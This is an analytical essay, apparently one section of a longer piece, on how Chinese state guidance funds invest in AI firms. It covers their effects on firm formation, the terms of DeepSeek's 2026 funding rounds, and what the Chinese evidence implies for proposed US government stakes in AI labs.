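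The economists do not measure founders' loyalty to the Communist Party, the use of the firms' software for surveillance, the state's control over a firm after it invests, or the funds' financial returns. They could have studied some of this with the data they had. The registration records list each firm's executives and every change among them, so a researcher could check whether managers leave after a government fund invests. The economists used "facial recognition" as one of the keywords to identify AI firms, but they do not report how many state-backed firms it describes. Returns would be harder to calculate because the records show who owns a firm but not the price at which a fund sold its stake.

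In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Andrew Kao, Yang and Yuchtman directly measured a political use of AI. They compared government contracts for facial recognition, including police contracts, with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the software after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The purpose of such a purchase is fairly clear, because police buy facial recognition to use it. The purpose of a state investment is harder to identify, because a stake in a firm looks the same in the registry whether officials wanted dividends, jobs or influence.

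### Fewer new firms in cities with funds

Local growth is an easier aim to test, because researchers can count new firms. In *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, Isabelle Zhang (2025) summarises her study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years. She did not need to separate state money from private money, because she asked only whether a city had committed public money to venture investment. Cities did so in different years, so she supplemented the usual difference-in-differences comparison with a stacked event study, which builds a separate comparison for the cities that started in each year and then pools the results.

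After a city started a programme, early-stage VC investment rose significantly, but founders started significantly fewer firms overall. Zhang found that new firms became more common in sectors that the government supports, such as semiconductors and new energy, and less common elsewhere.

To find out why, she interviewed 22 VC practitioners, financial advisers and lawyers. They told her that private investors move towards the government's chosen sectors because this makes it easier to raise more money, get regulatory approval and list a company on the stock market. Many programmes also protect fund managers from liability when an investment in a supported sector fails, but expose them to more legal risk if they back anything else.

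Isabelle Zhang's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The abstract in CUHK Law's *CCTL Corporate Law and Governance Cluster Seminar* (2025) does not give sizes either, and its wording, that the programmes "are associated with" fewer new firms, is more cautious. Her measure treats a city that committed a few million yuan the same as one that committed billions. Some founders may also have gone to another city, in which case the national loss would be smaller than the sum of the local losses.

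Cheng and colleagues estimate that for each 1 percent increase in a city's exposure to the 2014 budget reform, measured by its earlier subsidy rate, the number of new firms fell by 0.08 percent. A city with 10 percent more exposure than another would therefore have about eight fewer new firms per thousand. But the reform also limited subsidies, so some of the missing firms may be ones that founders would have started only to collect subsidies.

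The two studies interpret the decline differently. Cheng and colleagues consider it partly good news, because the firms that started had more registered capital. They suggest that government VC is more selective than subsidies and so discourages weaker founders. Zhang's results by sector fit this explanation poorly. If state funds discouraged weak founders, the number of new firms should fall in the sectors where those funds invest, but that is where it rose. Registered capital is also a loose measure of quality, since it reflects a firm's size more than its promise.

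Zhang's finding is consistent with the strong growth of state-backed AI firms. Suppose 1,000 firms start in a city each year, 200 of them in supported sectors. After the city opens a fund, 50 more firms start each year in the supported sectors and 100 fewer start in the others, so the total falls to 950. The fund backs ten AI firms, and all ten do well. A researcher who compares those ten with other AI firms will conclude that the fund works. The comparison cannot include the 100 firms that never registered.

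The AI study is particularly likely to miss such losses because AI is a supported sector. Its comparison group, AI firms without VC, comes from the part of the economy that gains new firms, while the losses occur in industries outside the sample.

### Waste inside the favoured sectors

State money can also produce too many similar firms in the sectors it favours. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* draws on several weeks of interviews with investors and start-up employees in China. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that will show progress before their next review. Many follow signals from Beijing and pick the same industries. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. More than 150 manufacturers have since entered the humanoid robot market. Some data centres that companies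 built in the AI boom stand idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

The AI study's software count would treat every one of those similar language models as a gain.

Wang nevertheless considers the system effective at building industries, though poor at earning returns. Competition among model companies cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent. That hurt investors but helped AI to spread, which the government wanted. Wang compares this to electric vehicles, where about 400 of 500 young companies closed and some of the survivors became leading exporters. But the electric vehicle companies grew through subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences, so their success is weak evidence that buying stakes works. It does show why officials and investors can disagree about whether a policy has failed, since a government that wanted an export industry got one even though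 investors in the 400 closed companies lost money.

### Two new national funds

The central government has added two large funds since the AI study's data ended. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, the industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan (8.2 billion dollars). The money came from the third phase of the state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. The AI fund invests across the AI supply chain, from chips and data to applications.

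The second, a national venture capital guidance fund, opened on 26 December 2025 with 100 billion yuan. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), the fund will last 20 years and put at least 70 percent of its capital into seed-stage and early-stage firms. The government sets the policy direction, and professional managers chosen by competition raise and invest the money. Unlike many of the local funds, the national fund does not require its managers to invest a set amount in any one place.

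Without such a rule, state money could move towards the coast. The fund works through three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao bay. These areas already have much of the country's private VC. If the regional funds' managers look for the best returns nearby, government investment will start to go to the same places as private investment, and firms in inland provinces will gain little.

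The effect on the hometown advantage depends on what causes that advantage. If the cause is local knowledge, managers free to invest anywhere may still choose nearby firms, but only the good ones, and the advantage could grow. If the cause is help from the city government, a fund without a city's support should have a smaller advantage. A researcher could compare the new fund's nearby investments with those of city funds in the same places, which would come closer to separating these explanations than Beraja and colleagues could.

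Any change in the national pattern will probably be slow. Wang puts the capital committed to all guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, so the new fund adds only about 1.3 percent. Officials hope it will attract far more money from local governments and private investors, and Xinhua reports that they expect more than 600 sub-funds. But a local government that invests in a sub-fund may want to set its own conditions.

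### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is an unusual recipient of state money. It had a strong record and many willing private investors, so it needed neither the government's capital nor the signal that a government stake might send. Political aims are therefore a more likely reason for a state fund to invest in a firm like DeepSeek than in an unknown start-up.

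DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of it. The Big Fund did not lead the round, despite earlier speculation that it would.

The terms were more unusual than the amount. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) relays an account of them that two unnamed people gave the technology news site The Information. Outside investors, including the internet company Tencent with 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL with 5 billion, had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes in DeepSeek and may not sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan in the company directly, with voting rights and no restriction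 on selling. Jiang's sources support the size of the round and Liang's share of it, but the voting terms come from The Information's two sources.

The fund's one billion yuan was 2 percent of the round. At DeepSeek's reported value of between 338 billion and 400 billion yuan, that bought roughly 0.25 to 0.3 percent of the company. Yet the fund got rights that Tencent could not get with ten times as much money. The stake is too small to outvote Liang, and access to information does not explain the special terms, since the other investors were promised financial information too. Perhaps the fund wanted a formal voice in the company, or perhaps a state body would not place public money under a founder's control.

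The founder, Liang, wanted to know whose money he was taking, so his team also asked to check the real identity of every limited partner behind the funds that invested. Beraja and colleagues had to work out whose money was behind investments from four layers of shareholder records.

State-linked investors played a larger part in the next round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Registration records available by November 2026 identify some of the investors. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money. China Telecom, another state company, invested less. Tencent and funds backed by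 CATL were the largest contributors, with about 9.6 percent each.

The investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, which was valued at about 615.5 billion yuan in the round. China Mobile's part of that stake is about 1.3 percent of the company, worth around 8 billion yuan and several times what the national AI fund bought in June. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether the new investors have voting rights. China Mobile is not a government guidance fund, so a study that counted only such funds would miss most of the state's money in DeepSeek.

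### Steering a supply chain

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China (2026) that the DeepSeek investment is part of a plan for the whole AI industry. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School compare the Chinese state to the owner of a large digital platform. In their account, the state attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and then makes it hard for them to leave. Chinese technology companies invest in a similar way. Alibaba, for example, has stakes in several AI labs and paid for some of them partly in cloud computing credits, which tie the labs to its data centres.

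By this account, the national AI fund wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips. The models are open source and have many users abroad, so developers who build on them might buy Chinese hardware too. DeepSeek worked closely with the chip and telecoms company Huawei on its V4 models, which can reportedly run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The fund also grew out of the Big Fund, which makes an interest in chips plausible.

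DeepSeek was already working with Huawei when Zhang wrote, before the fund's investment had closed, which weakens the case that the stake itself matters. American export controls give any Chinese AI company a reason to prepare for domestic chips, with or without a state shareholder. A better test would be whether companies the fund invests in switch to Chinese chips sooner than similar companies it doesn't invest in.

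Critics in the United States point to waste and corruption in the state chip funds that preceded the AI fund. Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* argues more broadly that guidance funds allocate money on political grounds and that many of their projects fail to advance innovation. Zhang replies that the critics overlook the change in strategy and that state investment should not be dismissed as inefficient. But even a coherent strategy can cost too much. The argument is hard to settle by example, because the Big Fund offers evidence for both sides. Its first phase backed the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC, which Wang counts among the national champions it helped to build, but the corruption that critics cite occurred in the same family of funds.

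### Lessons for other governments

Beraja and colleagues are cautious about what other countries can learn from their results, and the American debate over government stakes in AI companies shows why. Angela Zhang writes in The Wire China that in mid-2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other leading labs. President Trump and the left-leaning senator Bernie Sanders have shown interest in a public fund that would give citizens a share of the wealth from AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas.

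The economists caution that many economies lack the problems that may make state funds useful in China, where founders cannot always move to a technology hub and investors struggle to predict policy. An American founder can move to San Francisco, and the largest labs hardly need a government to attract investors' attention. Government stakes in the United States would need another justification, such as sharing the profits.

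The Chinese evidence is of little help in judging a public wealth fund, which would need to know the financial return on its stakes. Beraja and colleagues did not measure that return, and faster growth in the number of software products would not by itself pay a dividend. They also warn that nobody yet knows whether the innovation from state funds justifies the money, or whether other policies would achieve more with it.

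Finally, they warn that officials' discretion creates a risk of corruption and political capture, in which private or political interests take control of public decisions. They call for other institutions to limit this risk. Wei and colleagues consider guidance funds even harder to supervise than traditional policies, partly because technology finance is technical. An outside auditor can more easily check whether a subsidy reached the right firm than whether an official paid a fair price for 5 percent of a start-up.

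State investment can also give a company influence over the government. Angela Zhang points out that a government with a stake in an AI lab may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, and may feel obliged to rescue it if it fails. Private fund managers in China worry that a state investor will interfere too much, but in the United States the risk may be too little interference, because strict rules would lower the value of the government's own shares. A fund without voting rights, run separately from the agencies that regulate AI, would make direct interference harder, but the government would still profit from lenient rules.
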